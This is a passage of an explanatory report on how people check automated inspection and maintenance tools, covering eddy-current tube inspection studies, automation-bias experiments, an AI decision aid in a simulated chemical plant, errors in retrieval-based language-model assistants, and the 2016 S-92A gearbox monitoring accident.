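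Inspectors used two kinds of probe. A bobbin coil travels quickly along the whole tube, and a slower rotating probe gives a more detailed picture of suspicious places. Analysts can report doubtful signals from the bobbin coil because the rotating probe will be used to check them. Their false-alarm rate with the bobbin coil was 44% in dented sections at the support plates, about 2% elsewhere at the support plates, and 0.1% in the open stretches of tube between them.

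The teams found most of the dangerous cracks. At support plates and in open stretches of tube, they detected more than 95% of the cracks that would leak or fail at three times the normal pressure difference. They did less well near the tube sheet, the thick plate that holds the ends of the tubes. There, the weakest team found about 60% of the cracks that went 60% of the way through the tube wall, and the best team found about 80%.

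These results may slightly overstate the analysts' skill. Electrical noise in the model's bobbin-coil data was about half the level in data from seven real plants, and noise makes shallow cracks harder to see. The researchers also estimated the depth of most cracks from eddy-current data, because cutting up every tube would have been too expensive. They checked the method by cutting up 23 similar specimens and 13 tubes from the model.

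### When the third person makes the result worse

Resolution analysts can remove false alarms, but they can also dismiss real cracks. The NRC examined three cracks with bobbin-coil signals that were hard to interpret. The table shows how many of the 11 teams ended up with each result.

| | Crack 39% through the wall | Crack 67% through the wall | Very short crack 99% through the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
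| Everyone reported the crack | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Resolution analysts reported it, although at least one reader had missed it | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Resolution analysts dismissed it, although at least one reader had reported it | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Everyone missed it | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The final report was right in 17 of the 33 cases. In 13 others, a reader had found the crack, but the resolution analysts rejected the finding. If a report from either reader had been enough, the teams would have reported the crack in up to 30 cases. The researchers suggest it might be prudent to limit resolution analysts' influence over reports of cracks like these.

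The three cracks were chosen because they were difficult, so they cannot show how often this happens in ordinary work. Accepting every report would also bring back the false alarms that resolution analysts are there to remove. As with clearing a gearbox alert, a sensible compromise is to let analysts dismiss a disputed signal only when they have new evidence, such as a reading from another probe.

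Even new evidence can mislead an inspector. One crack at a support plate, about ten millimetres long and almost through the wall, gave a strong bobbin-coil signal of 4.5 to 8 volts. The rotating probe measured only about 0.2 volts, and teams reading its data missed the crack. The tube would have leaked at a pressure difference well below three times the normal one. The rotating probe is better than the bobbin coil at identifying the type of flaw, but in some cases it may be worse at detecting it. When a strong signal conflicts with a weak one, an inspector needs to explain the strong one before dismissing it.

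### Why independence matters

Suppose two readers each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, they both miss a flaw only 1% of the time (10% of 10%). Now suppose the second reader sees the first reader's result and, when it is "no flaw", simply accepts it 60% of the time. The rest of the time the second reader examines the data properly and misses 10% of flaws as before. If m is each reader's miss rate and a is the share of "no flaw" results that the second reader accepts unread, the share of flaws that both miss is

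m × (a + (1 − a)m)

With these figures, both readers miss 0.10 × (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10), or 6.4%, of the flaws. The second reader catches about a third of the flaws that the first one missed, although the inspection record still shows two readings. The calculation is the same if the first reader is a program.

Keeping the readers apart removes only one source of shared error, because some flaws are hard for everyone. Suppose 90% of flaws are easy, and each reader misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard, and each reader misses 82% of those. Each reader then misses 10% of flaws overall, and both miss about 6.8%, almost all of them hard ones, even if they never communicate.

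In the round robin, all 11 teams missed one crack near the tube sheet that went 60% of the way through the wall. If the teams' misses were independent, the chance of all 11 missing the same crack would be about 1 in 24,000, even if every team missed 40% of cracks that deep, as the weakest did. The crack much more likely gave a signal that trained analysts tend not to recognise, so a twelfth team reading the same data would probably have missed it too.

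A second reader adds most when they are likely to make different mistakes from the first. Software and a person may be a better pair than two people with the same training, because a program doesn't get tired and a person can notice a signal that doesn't fit the program's rules. But neither can find a crack that left no usable signal in the recording, so the plant needs another inspection method for those cracks.

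### How software compared with the analysts

Argonne later ran the Zetec program on the bobbin-coil data that the 11 teams had read. The researchers adjusted the settings on 13 of the tubes and tried them on 12 more before applying the program to the whole model. At the support plates, they compared a single set of detection rules with several overlapping sets.

| Support plates | One set of rules | Several sets of rules |
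|---|---|---|
| Flaws missed | 23 | 12 |
| False alarms | 49 | 93 |
| Entries on the list | 204 | 404 |

The extra rules found 11 more flaws but raised 44 more false alarms, or four for each additional flaw. That is worthwhile if a rotating probe can check each alarm quickly. Nearly all the additional flaws were at dented support plates. In the open stretches of tube, adding a second set of rules increased false alarms from 81 to 175 and improved detection only slightly. Near the top of the tube sheet, the program found nearly all the important flaws but raised false alarms in more than 30% of the sound sections. An operator would probably want the extra rules at dents but not along the whole tube.

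At the support plates, the program had a higher detection rate than the teams' combined result when it used several sets of rules, but a lower rate when it used one. In the open stretches, it did better than the teams whether it used several sets or one. The NRC concludes that such software can match or exceed manual reading if the operator tolerates more false alarms.

However, the comparison favours the software, because the researchers tuned it on tubes from the same model and aimed to detect all the flaws at the support plates. The human teams had a training manual and sample data but could not adjust their reading after seeing the results. Detection also got measurably worse when the researchers raised the voltage limits by only 0.1 to 0.2 volts and told the program to ignore the shallowest flaws. A plant with noisier data might make this kind of change to shorten the list.

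In 2016 several American nuclear operators were using programs of this kind, which could replace the primary analyst, the secondary analyst or both. Guidelines from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research organisation, set conditions for replacing both. The two programs should be independent, meaning they use different kinds of algorithm, and products from different vendors may not qualify as independent if their detection methods are similar. At least one team of people should also review how the programs classified the signals.

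EPRI's general qualification test requires a program to show a detection rate of at least 80%, with 90% confidence, for every category of flaw. A program that found 11 out of 11 flaws would just meet that standard. Testers record false alarms, but these don't affect whether the program passes. Plants can take false alarms into account in their own tests, which should include the kinds of damage they expect to find.

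Any program built on past examples can miss new kinds of damage. The NRC recommends including manual analysis as part of the process or as oversight, especially when software replaces both analysts. Manual analysis can reveal unfamiliar damage only if people read some of the data that the programs left unmarked.

### Trainees checking an automated aid

Bertović tested how well people check an inspection list that they believe came from software. She recruited 70 trainees in non-destructive testing at two training organisations. After half an hour of instruction, they checked eddy-current images from seven welds of the kind planned for spent-fuel canisters. The images contained 36 real flaws. Each trainee also received a report, supposedly produced by an automated aid, that listed the flaws and their sizes.

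Bertović had in fact prepared the reports herself and planted seven errors in them. The reports left out three real flaws, gave the wrong size for two and listed two that did not exist. She told half the trainees that the aid was almost always correct and the other half that it was not always correct. The difference in wording had no measurable effect on how the trainees rated the aid.

She analysed the results of 68 trainees, having excluded two who changed the size of almost every flaw. On average they accepted:

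- 1.75 of the three missed flaws (58%)
- 0.97 of the two wrong sizes (49%)
- 1.07 of the two false alarms (54%)

That makes about 3.8 of the seven errors, or 54%. Every trainee accepted at least one.

The trainees also rejected correct results. About 71% changed the size of at least one flaw that the report had measured correctly, and 15% discarded at least one real flaw that it had listed. On average, they got the size wrong for about 11% of the correctly measured flaws.

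Checking raised the share of flaws detected from 91% to 94% but lowered the share of detected flaws with the right size from 94% to 86%. The formula for human review given earlier accounts for most of this drop. The aid mis-sized 6% of the flaws it listed. The trainees corrected about half of those errors but changed 11% of the correct sizes to wrong ones, so the formula predicts an error rate of about 13%, close to the 14% that Bertović measured. An employer could reduce these mistaken changes by requiring an inspector to measure a flaw twice before changing its recorded size.

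Many of the trainees skipped required checks. The instructions told them to zoom in on and measure all 36 flaws, but screen recordings of 44 trainees show that 57% zoomed in on every flaw and only 39% measured every one. Those who accepted two or three of the missed flaws had zoomed in and measured less often than the others. This fits automation bias, but it doesn't prove that skipping the checks caused the errors. Trainees who found the task confusing might have checked less and recognised fewer errors.

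### What the trainee experiment can and cannot establish

The experiment had no control group reading the same images without the aid. Some trainees may have overlooked the three flaws missing from the report even without the aid, because the flaws were hard to see. Bertović relied on earlier research to argue that automation bias was a likely cause. In one flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people with an automated aid had a detection rate of 59%, compared with 97% for people without one. That is strong evidence that automation bias exists, but it does not show how much of the 54% was due to it.

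The trainees knew something about non-destructive testing, but none had experience evaluating this kind of data. They also used simplified software and a spreadsheet that set the rule for sizing each flaw. Bertović suspects that mistakes with the spreadsheet, or a misunderstanding of the task, caused much of the unnecessary resizing. Experienced inspectors using their own equipment would probably replace fewer correct sizes with wrong ones.

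It is less clear that they would accept fewer of the aid's errors. Bertović cites a study of professional pilots in which the more experienced pilots tended to rely more on automated cues. The aid in her experiment also made unusually many errors, in 18% of the items, and its first error always appeared early. Trainees who noticed an error early went on to accept fewer errors overall. Noticing it may have put them on guard, but people who are good at spotting errors will also tend to spot the first one sooner.

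An inspector whose software has been right for months gets no such warning. In an experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman, also cited by Bertović, people working with a highly reliable aid were less likely to notice its failures. The 54% is therefore not a reliable estimate for a working inspection office, where the figure could be higher or lower. The experiment that produced it does show that telling people to check everything and warning them that the aid can be wrong is not enough to make them check everything.

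### Effort when two people share an inspection

People sometimes put less effort into a task when they share responsibility for it, which psychologists call social loafing. A first reader may relax because a colleague will check the work, and a second reader may relax because an expert has already done the inspection. Bertović tested both possibilities with simulated inspection data. People who believed that someone would repeat their inspection worked as hard as when they worked alone. People who checked the work of a supposedly experienced inspector did not reduce their effort either, and found flaws that the inspector had missed.

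These results are encouraging, but the conditions made loafing unlikely. The inspector's work contained 13 errors, more than Bertović had intended, so the checkers could soon see that it was poor. The task took only about an hour, and many participants found it interesting. Someone checking the thousandth report from a colleague who is nearly always right may behave differently. In a 1986 survey that Bertović cites, 66% of inspectors thought they were unlikely to find anything another inspector had missed.

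Bertović still recommends keeping the second reader independent, so that they don't know who read the data first or what that person found. If a company calls in another inspector after someone has found a critical flaw, it should not mention the flaw. Each reader should be identifiable and receive feedback on their own results. She also criticises the common practice of calling it a second inspection when a supervisor watches the inspector or looks over the report sheets, because the supervisor hasn't searched for flaws.

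The same precautions would work with software. For the most critical areas, such as the engine blades most likely to crack, an airline could hide the software's marks until the inspector has recorded a result. Elsewhere, the inspector could start from the marked video. Hiding the marks everywhere would lose most of the time the software saves, and an inspector rushing through unmarked video might find fewer flaws than one carefully checking marked video.

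## Using tools that recommend actions or answer questions

An inspector can compare a marked crack with the recording it came from. A recommended action takes more checking because it combines a diagnosis with a remedy, and either can be wrong. For a cooling-water pump, an alert might read "bearing temperature high", while a recommendation might read "outboard bearing worn; run at 70% load and replace on Thursday". The engineer has to judge whether the bearing is worn, whether a new one would fix the problem, and whether the pump can last until Thursday. If the tool diagnoses correctly 90% of the time, and 90% of its correct diagnoses come with a suitable remedy, both are right only 81% of the time.

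A remedy can also be sensible when the diagnosis is wrong. The bearing might be hot because it is worn, short of oil or poorly cooled. Reducing the load would probably delay a failure in all three cases, but adding oil would help in only one and might hide a leak. An engineer who can't determine the cause before the night shift can still choose an action that is safe for every likely cause.

### Four kinds of support in a simulated chemical plant

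*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of such recommendations on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few university staff. After about an hour of training, they spent an hour dealing with three faults. They operated the plant rather than repairing it, but the advice had the same form as a maintenance recommendation.

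The researchers divided them into four groups of 23:

- Group 1 had paper procedures and a list of alarms that all looked equally important.
- Group 2 had paper procedures and alarms coloured by priority.
- Group 3 had coloured alarms and procedures on a screen.
- Group 4 had everything that group 3 had, plus an AI tool that detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and proposed steps to recover.

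*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI tool with two parts. The first was a probability model that used expert knowledge, including the plant's physical equations. The second was a model trained by trial and error on a simulator, and it suggested exact settings, such as how far to open a valve.

In the first scenario, an automatic pressure controller failed and participants had to adjust the flow of nitrogen into a tank by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, so they had to switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. The third began with a failed temperature controller and produced a flood of alarms. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field operator dealt with the cooling system.

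Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, analysed the results of 87 participants. In the first two scenarios, people with the AI tool reacted and recovered faster than group 3 and had fewer alarms. In the second scenario, they also chose settings closer to those in the procedure and kept the tank in a safer state. During the alarm flood, the tool did not clearly improve any measure of performance. Its users acknowledged more alarms, but their error rate did not differ significantly from group 3's.

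### Conflicting estimates for the alarm flood

The researchers estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models, which disagree about the hardest scenario.

| Estimated chance of success | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup nitrogen, Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Backup nitrogen, logistic regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
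| Alarm flood, Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Alarm flood, logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

In the alarm flood, the Bayesian network puts coloured alarms with paper procedures first, while the logistic regression puts the AI tool first. The way the regression handles the groups probably explains much of the difference. It calculates the probability of an error as

1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

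where each x is a measurement, such as the number of alarms, and each b is its weight. The regression has a single weight for the group number. Moving from group 1 to group 2 therefore changes the sum by the same amount, in the same direction, as moving from group 3 to group 4. A model built like this tends to show steady improvement from the first group to the last, even if a group in the middle did best. The Bayesian network can represent a different pattern in each scenario, so its ranking is more believable here.

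Even so, the gap between 52% and 31% amounts to only four or five people. Group 2 made significantly fewer errors than group 1 during the flood, but there was no significant difference between groups 2 and 3 or between groups 3 and 4. The researchers also made nearly 100 comparisons, and about five of those would look significant by chance alone. Colouring the alarms by priority probably helped, but the experiment gives no good reason to think that the AI tool helped or harmed people during the flood.

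### Which behaviour predicted a correct response

The 2025 analysis also examined whether a plant could predict errors from its ordinary computer logs, without eye trackers. The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of the attempts correctly, but the scenarios differed so much in difficulty that simply predicting success in the first two and failure in the third would have been right about 82% of the time.

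The number of alarms was the best predictor, followed by the scenario. Participants' response time and the number of alarms they acknowledged and plant diagrams they opened added less. Reaction time, the delay before the first control action, had no predictive value in either model. On this evidence, how quickly operators first touch the controls is a poor basis for a supervisor to judge them.

Some of the better predictors are hard to use as advice. More alarms go off when a plant gets out of control, so a high count may result from the error. In the third scenario, "response time" meant how long the participant kept the reactor's cooling under control, which is almost the same as success. In the regression, people who opened more plant diagrams made fewer errors, although Amazu and colleagues had treated opening extra diagrams as a possible sign of poor awareness. The extra diagrams may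 have helped people check what was happening in the plant.

When the researchers added questionnaires, participants who rated their own awareness higher made fewer errors, and those who reported a heavier workload made more. However, participants who answered after the scenario may already have known how it had gone, and someone who knows they let a reactor overheat is unlikely to rate their awareness highly.

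### Less work and possibly less awareness

Abbas and colleagues compared 47 participants with and without the AI tool, apparently groups 3 and 4 of the same experiment. People with the tool reported a lower workload. The paper's results and discussion report lower awareness of the plant with the tool, but its abstract and conclusion report an increase. The detailed results deserve more weight, and they fit the eye-tracking data, in which people with the tool looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures.

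Reduced awareness may do little harm while the advice is right and easy to follow. In the alarm flood it was hard to follow because the best cooling setting kept moving up and down. Software can make such changes continuously, but a person who reads each number and then moves a slider is always late. During the flood, the AI group's accuracy fell and its workload rose. Abbas and colleagues suggest either automating such a task fully or leaving it to people without giving them exact settings to follow. They also say the software should allow for human delay. A maintenance planner has a similar problem if a tool revises its list of urgent jobs every hour, faster than the workshop can finish them.

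Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that several participants did not immediately notice the AI tool's suggestions, and that others skipped crucial steps while following them. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the tool only when they had no time to follow the full procedure.

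Participants who tried to follow both the tool and the approved procedure sometimes thought the two conflicted. The tool's steps were a shortened version of the procedure, adapted to the current state of the plant, so a step could appear in one and not the other. Participants who saw a conflict lost trust in the tool and stopped using it. A designer could reduce this confusion by showing which step of the procedure each suggestion comes from and why the tool left out the steps in between.

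### What student participants can show about experienced operators

Students are useful for finding faults in a display. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button when trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. An experienced operator under pressure could make the same mistake, or could miss a suggestion that appears where they aren't looking.

The experiment provides much less evidence about how far experienced operators would benefit from the AI tool. They know their plant and have practised its procedures, so a shortened list of steps might save them less time. They might also ignore the tool more often. Abbas and colleagues looked closely at six users of the tool. Those more familiar with industry tended to prefer the procedures, while the least experienced favoured the AI suggestions, but six people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Training and familiarity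 did not predict errors in the 2025 analysis, but nearly all the participants were beginners, so their experience varied little.

More seriously, the researchers treated the tool's suggested settings as the best available response and measured participants' errors against them. The experiment can therefore show whether people follow good advice but not whether they would notice bad advice, which is where an experienced operator should have the greatest advantage. Like the inspection experiments, the simulator sessions were too short to show long-term habits.

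### How a language-model assistant builds an answer

The AI tool in the simulator covered a few prepared faults. A language-model assistant accepts almost any question, so it is useful to a mechanic with an unusual problem, but its answers are harder to test in advance.

Many assistants search a company's documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Software first divides the manuals and past work orders into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. It converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a mechanic asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and compares it with every passage. A common measure of similarity is

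similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

where q is the list for the question and p the list for a passage. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line removes the effect of their lengths. A score of 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

The software then gives the language model the question and the highest-scoring passages, perhaps five. The model writes its answer a fragment of a word at a time, choosing each fragment based on the passages, the question and what it has already written. It may also draw on patterns it learned in training, possibly from manuals for other equipment.

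Some assistants fetch data in a more controlled way. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, tested a chatbot that used a fixed set of functions to look up machine signals, alarms and maintenance records. This works well for records with clear fields, because a search for one serial number can exclude every other machine. Manuals are harder to search this way, because the relevant condition may be in a note three pages earlier.

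### Where errors enter

The search can return the manual for the wrong version of the equipment. Manuals for two versions of a pump may use identical sentences and differ only in a serial number and a torque value. Their similarity scores might be 0.91 and 0.90, a difference that is almost no help in identifying which version the mechanic is working on. The search can also return an out-of-date revision if nobody has removed it from the collection. A company can reduce these errors by making the software filter documents by serial number and revision before it searches, if the documents are labelled correctly.

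A missing passage is harder to notice. The search may find the step for tightening a bolt but not the warning on the previous page to release the pressure first. The mechanic could then get hurt even if every sentence in the answer is accurate.

The model can also invent a step. If the passages describe removing a valve but not refitting it, the model may add refitting instructions typical of other valves. The invented step will probably read as smoothly as the real ones. A source link beside it helps only if the mechanic opens it and checks that the step is there.

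Unsupported diagnoses often come from past work orders. Suppose a mechanic asks why a pump is vibrating, and the search finds 12 old jobs where someone replaced a bearing. The assistant may answer that the bearing is worn. But a work order records what people did and may not show whether the repair worked. If three of those pumps needed repair again within a fortnight, the bearing may never have been the problem. Old work orders are useful for deciding what to inspect, but they are weak evidence about the cause and have no authority as instructions.

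Errors in search and reporting add up. If the search finds the right passage 95% of the time and the model then reports it correctly 98% of the time, about 93% of the answers will be right. That would be excellent for deciding which chapter to open, but if the tool were used to look up torque values, about seven in every 100 would be wrong.

### Checking a torque value

If a mechanic asks for the torque on a hydraulic pump's mounting bolts and the assistant answers "45 N·m" with a link to a manual, the mechanic should use the answer to find the relevant instruction, then work from the approved, current manual.

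1. Read the part and serial numbers on the equipment itself. The plate on this pump shows serial number 2210.
2. Open the manual in the company's controlled library, rather than relying on the text in the answer. Check that it is the latest revision and look for temporary changes.
3. Find the task and confirm that it applies to this unit. Here, 45 N·m applies to pumps up to serial number 2000, while later ones take 34 N·m.
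4. Read the whole task, including its warnings and notes. The manual says to oil the threads of the newer bolts and tighten them in two stages. The assistant's answer mentioned neither.
5. Check the unit on the wrench. Setting 34 on a wrench marked in pound-feet would apply about 46 N·m.
6. Do the work as the manual describes and record its reference and revision. Report the wrong answer to whoever maintains the assistant.

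If the manual has no value for this pump, or if two approved documents disagree, the mechanic should stop and ask the company's engineers or the manufacturer. Rephrasing the question to the assistant might produce a more convincing answer, but the mechanic still wouldn't have the authority to act on it.

Tightening oiled threads to 45 N·m instead of 34 N·m would clamp the joint with about a third more force than the designer intended. A rough formula for the clamping force is F = T / (K × d), where T is the torque, d is the bolt's diameter and K allows for friction. K might be 0.20 for dry threads and 0.15 for oiled ones. For a 10 mm bolt, the older pump's 45 N·m on dry threads gives about 22,500 newtons, and 34 N·m on oiled threads gives nearly the same. Applying 45 N·m to oiled threads gives 30,000 newtons. The wrench would still click at its setting, so a colleague who checked only the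 wrench against the assistant's answer would find nothing wrong.

An assistant can save time even if mechanics still have to open the manual, because finding the right task among thousands of pages often takes longer than reading it. An assistant that opens the controlled manual at the right page may be more useful than one that writes a polished summary.

Isolation, the step that cuts off electricity or pressure before work starts, needs a further check at the machine. If the approved procedure names valve V-12, the mechanic still has to confirm that the valve with that label feeds the pump, because the pipework may have changed since the procedure was written. The mechanic must then lock the valve shut and test that the pressure has gone.

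### Conversation compared with dashboards

Asking a question can be quicker than searching through charts, but the advantage seems to depend on how much the person has to compare. Figliè and colleagues gave 134 industrial managers three tasks using simulated factory data. About half used a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the others used a dashboard with charts and filters for the same data. The easiest task was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the later ones required combining more information.

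| | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task: score | 93% | 86% |
| Easy task: time | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Medium task: score | 87% | 83% |
| Medium task: time | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hard task: score | 47% | 50% |
| Hard task: time | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

The chatbot clearly saved time on the easy task. Its users were slower on average on the harder tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Neither tool was reliably more accurate overall. Chatbot users reported less mental effort, and this advantage shrank but did not disappear after the first task.

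On the hardest task, people found the chatbot less tiring but scored no better with it, and average scores were around half marks with either tool. This combination could mislead an employer because, as with explanations of alerts, staff approval is a poor guide to whether decisions have improved.

Figliè and colleagues suggest that a chat is less convenient for comparing information because earlier answers scroll away, while a dashboard keeps many figures in view. They recommend combining the two. A maintenance planner might ask a chatbot when a pump last had a new bearing, but use a dashboard to decide which of 12 pumps to service first. The managers in their study were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's. They were more willing to rely on the chatbot's information if they could first verify it with another tool.

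The participants were managers recruited online. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice may explain part of the pattern. Dashboard users may have needed the first task to learn where everything was. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and would probably do better on the hard task. But a better model would not by itself make ten figures easier to compare in a chat window.

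### A laboratory test of fault diagnosis

*Evaluating Technicians' Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (Shin, Rothrock and Prabhu, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment with a more practical task. Despite the title, the participants were college students or other young adults. They had to find and replace four faulty parts in a nine-part electrical circuit that represented the door sensor on an automated machine tool.

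Fifteen people followed a fault tree, a fixed sequence of checks. Another 15 used a supposed AI system that showed the probability that each part was faulty. The researchers later recruited 15 more, who worked without either system.

| | Fault tree | "AI" probabilities | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 477 seconds | 563 seconds | 390 seconds |
| Parts checked | 8.2 | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| Sound parts replaced, per person | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
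| Workload score | 6.4 | 8.6 | 7.1 |

People using the AI probabilities were the slowest, and those without support were the fastest. The differences in workload and needless replacements were not statistically significant.

The advice in this experiment was no better than guessing, so the result does not show that AI diagnosis slows people down. The researchers assigned the probabilities artificially so that anyone who followed them would need eight checks. Someone who checked the nine parts in random order would also need eight on average to find all four faults. The group without support was also recruited separately, so its members may have differed from the others.

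The clumsy display did slow people down in the experiment. Shin and colleagues estimate that choosing from the list of probabilities added 2.65 seconds per check, or about 21 seconds per person, which explains roughly a quarter of the gap between the two support systems. They calculate that showing only the two most likely parts would save about eight seconds over the whole job. In a hangar, where one check can mean removing a panel, a tool that avoided a single unnecessary check would help far more than a faster screen.

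### Missing evidence from working technicians

None of these experiments followed working maintenance technicians or tested whether a language-model assistant led to better repairs. The 2026 comparison used the most similar technology, but its participants were managers analysing simulated data. Harris and Yellen's truck study did follow working technicians, but its tool raised alerts and left the technicians to choose the remedy.

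*Human-AI collaboration in Safety-critical Operational Decision-making* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, draws on interviews with two energy-sector practitioners and an AI security researcher. It suggests that staff form their level of trust in an AI tool before they start using it, and that failures to integrate such tools are mainly governance problems. Three interviews cannot establish either point, and they provide no count of wrong instructions, missed warnings or failed repairs. An employer introducing an assistant in 2026 would need to collect those figures from its own workshop.

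## Escalating a doubtful finding before release to service

A mechanic who doubts a tool's answer can ask an engineer, but asking protects people only if the equipment stays out of use until the reply comes. In December 2016, two engineers in Aberdeen saw something odd in a helicopter's vibration data, and the helicopter flew the next morning although nobody had explained it. The AAIB's *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018) reconstructs the events in unusual detail. Werfelman's *‘It Shouldn’t Do That’* (2018) places the accident in a cluster of accidents and incidents involving helicopters that serve offshore oil and gas platforms.

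### What the gearbox index measured

A helicopter's tail rotor stops the body from spinning, and the pilot steers by using pedals to change the angle of the rotor's blades. On the S-92A, a bearing inside the tail gearbox passes the movement of a non-rotating hydraulic piston to a rotating shaft. If the bearing seizes, the shaft can twist and break the piston, and the pilot loses control of the blades.

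The monitoring software measured the gearbox's vibration energy between 15,000 and 20,000 cycles per second, and compared it with the same helicopter's past:

index = vibration energy now / this helicopter's average energy since its last gearbox maintenance

The index was measured against an average from the helicopter's own data, so a healthy gearbox scores about 1. The limit was fixed at 1.75, and the software used no machine-learning model. On 27 December the index reached just over 17, nearly ten times the limit. Because the index covered several bearings, it could not show which one was failing.

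### From the first high reading to the accident

G-WNSR, operated by CHC Scotia, ran for 10.4 hours that day. The index first exceeded its limit after 6.9 hours, on the way out to the platforms. Two very high readings followed in the last hour before the helicopter returned to Aberdeen. The pilots could not have known, because the only warning of this kind the system could display in flight was that its data card was nearly full.

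Engineer A, as the AAIB calls him, was responsible for the helicopter that night. At about 5 pm the police rang him about an attempted break-in at his garage. He went home to meet them, returned an hour later, and took charge of G-WNSR. As usual, he reviewed the vibration data before doing anything else, in case it changed the rest of the night's work.

The main monitoring display was green. Engineer A then opened a separate tool for the gearbox index and saw that the red line marking the limit was much lower on the graph than usual. He asked a colleague, Engineer B, to look. They thought the index had probably gone over the limit. They tried several times to enlarge the graph, but nothing happened, so they began to suspect a software glitch. Engineer B went back to his own work. Engineer A was still uneasy and made a mental note to tell his supervisor before signing the release.

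He spent the rest of the evening on scheduled maintenance, including his own check of the safety-critical work. At about 11:45 pm, having forgotten the graph, he sat down at the same ground station, completed the paperwork and released the helicopter.

G-WNSR took off at 7:22 am. On the way to the Elgin platform, the system took 12 readings of the gearbox, and the last nine were above the limit. At 8:42, as the helicopter lifted off again with nine passengers, it swung 45 degrees to the right although the commander was pressing the left pedal fully. He landed and tried again, and the controls responded normally. The crew thought the wind had caused the swing.

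Five minutes later, about four feet above the deck of the West Franklin platform, the pilots lost control of the tail rotor. The helicopter hit the deck, turned through 187 degrees and stopped near the edge. Nobody was hurt. The AAIB concluded that the helicopter would most likely have come down uncontrolled in the sea if the failure had happened earlier in the flight.

CHC's monitoring specialists in Norway found the high readings that morning during their routine review of the previous day's data. They rang Aberdeen at 1:11 pm, more than four hours after the accident.

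### How the graph hid the peak

The graph automatically scaled to fit all the data since the last gearbox maintenance, 82 days earlier. On a graph 20 centimetres wide, the final hour would have taken up about a tenth of a millimetre at the right-hand edge. The vertical scale expanded to fit the peak of 17, so the limit line appeared about a tenth of the way up. More serious readings moved the line lower, making its position less familiar.

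In the gearbox tool, a user could enlarge part of the graph only by dragging the mouse down and to the right. Dragging in any other direction zoomed out, which did nothing if the graph was already fully zoomed out. In the main program, dragging up and to the right also zoomed in. Neither the user guide nor the training mentioned this difference, and the engineers had probably been dragging in a direction that worked in the main program.

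They expected a real peak to appear when they zoomed in, so when the graph did not change, they concluded there was no peak. The AAIB thinks that discussing it reinforced this conclusion for both of them. But the graph either showed a serious gearbox fault or was broken, in which case nobody had checked the gearbox. The helicopter should have stayed in the hangar until someone found out which.

The gearbox tool was added in 2007, but the original 2001 software could not accommodate it, and users had to find high readings by eye. A line of text reading "highest value 17, limit 1.75" would have shown in seconds that the reading was above its limit. Under CAA guidance, a ground station should identify the main indicators above their thresholds after each download, and alerting is normally automatic under the CAA's *AMC1 SPA.HOFO.155 Vibration health monitoring (VHM) system*.

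### Which weaknesses mattered

The AAIB could not determine why the bearing failed, but it concluded that CHC would have replaced the bearing before release if the engineers had identified the high readings. Several weaknesses contributed to the engineers missing those readings.

| Weakness | What happened | Would fixing it alone have kept the helicopter on the ground? |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic alert | The tool drew a graph but gave no message | Very probably, because CHC's engineers had to report alerts to the specialists in Norway |
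| Missing step in the flowchart | CHC's written procedure left out the gearbox check | No, because Engineer A did the check anyway |
| Scale of the graph | 82 days of data hid the last hour | Probably, if the graph had opened on the latest flight |
| Training | The course taught the correct drag but not what the others did | Perhaps, if the engineers had recognised why the zoom failed |
| Memory | Engineer A forgot to tell his supervisor | Probably, if the supervisor had then called the specialists |
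| Review the next day | The specialists looked after the helicopter had left | Yes, if they had finished before 7:22 am |

The missing step was still dangerous, since an engineer who followed the flowchart exactly would never have opened the graph.

Engineer A forgetting the note was the last failure that evening, but it should not take most of the blame. A procedure that depends on one person remembering something for a whole evening will eventually fail, even with a conscientious engineer. The AAIB suggests that he forgot the note because he was concentrating on the physical checks, and that thoughts of the break-in may have returned as he prepared to go home. G-WNSR needed no further work from the night shift, so he had no handover conversation that might have reminded him.

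The reading of 17 was far above the alert limit of 1.75 in the older program that the engineers on shift were using, so the limit was not to blame. The reading was also far above the limit of 2.5 in newer Sikorsky software for the same data, which CHC was trying out. That limit had been raised from 1.75 after a 2015 review to eliminate a high number of false alerts. Sikorsky also found that changing the limit would not have given more than the existing four flying hours of warning. New calculations aimed at this particular bearing would have given just over 16 hours.

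The newer software might have prevented the accident, even with its looser limit, because its opening page automatically listed high readings. Sikorsky had released it in May 2015, but operators also needed revisions to the maintenance manual, which Sikorsky did not issue until March 2017.

### Changes after the accident

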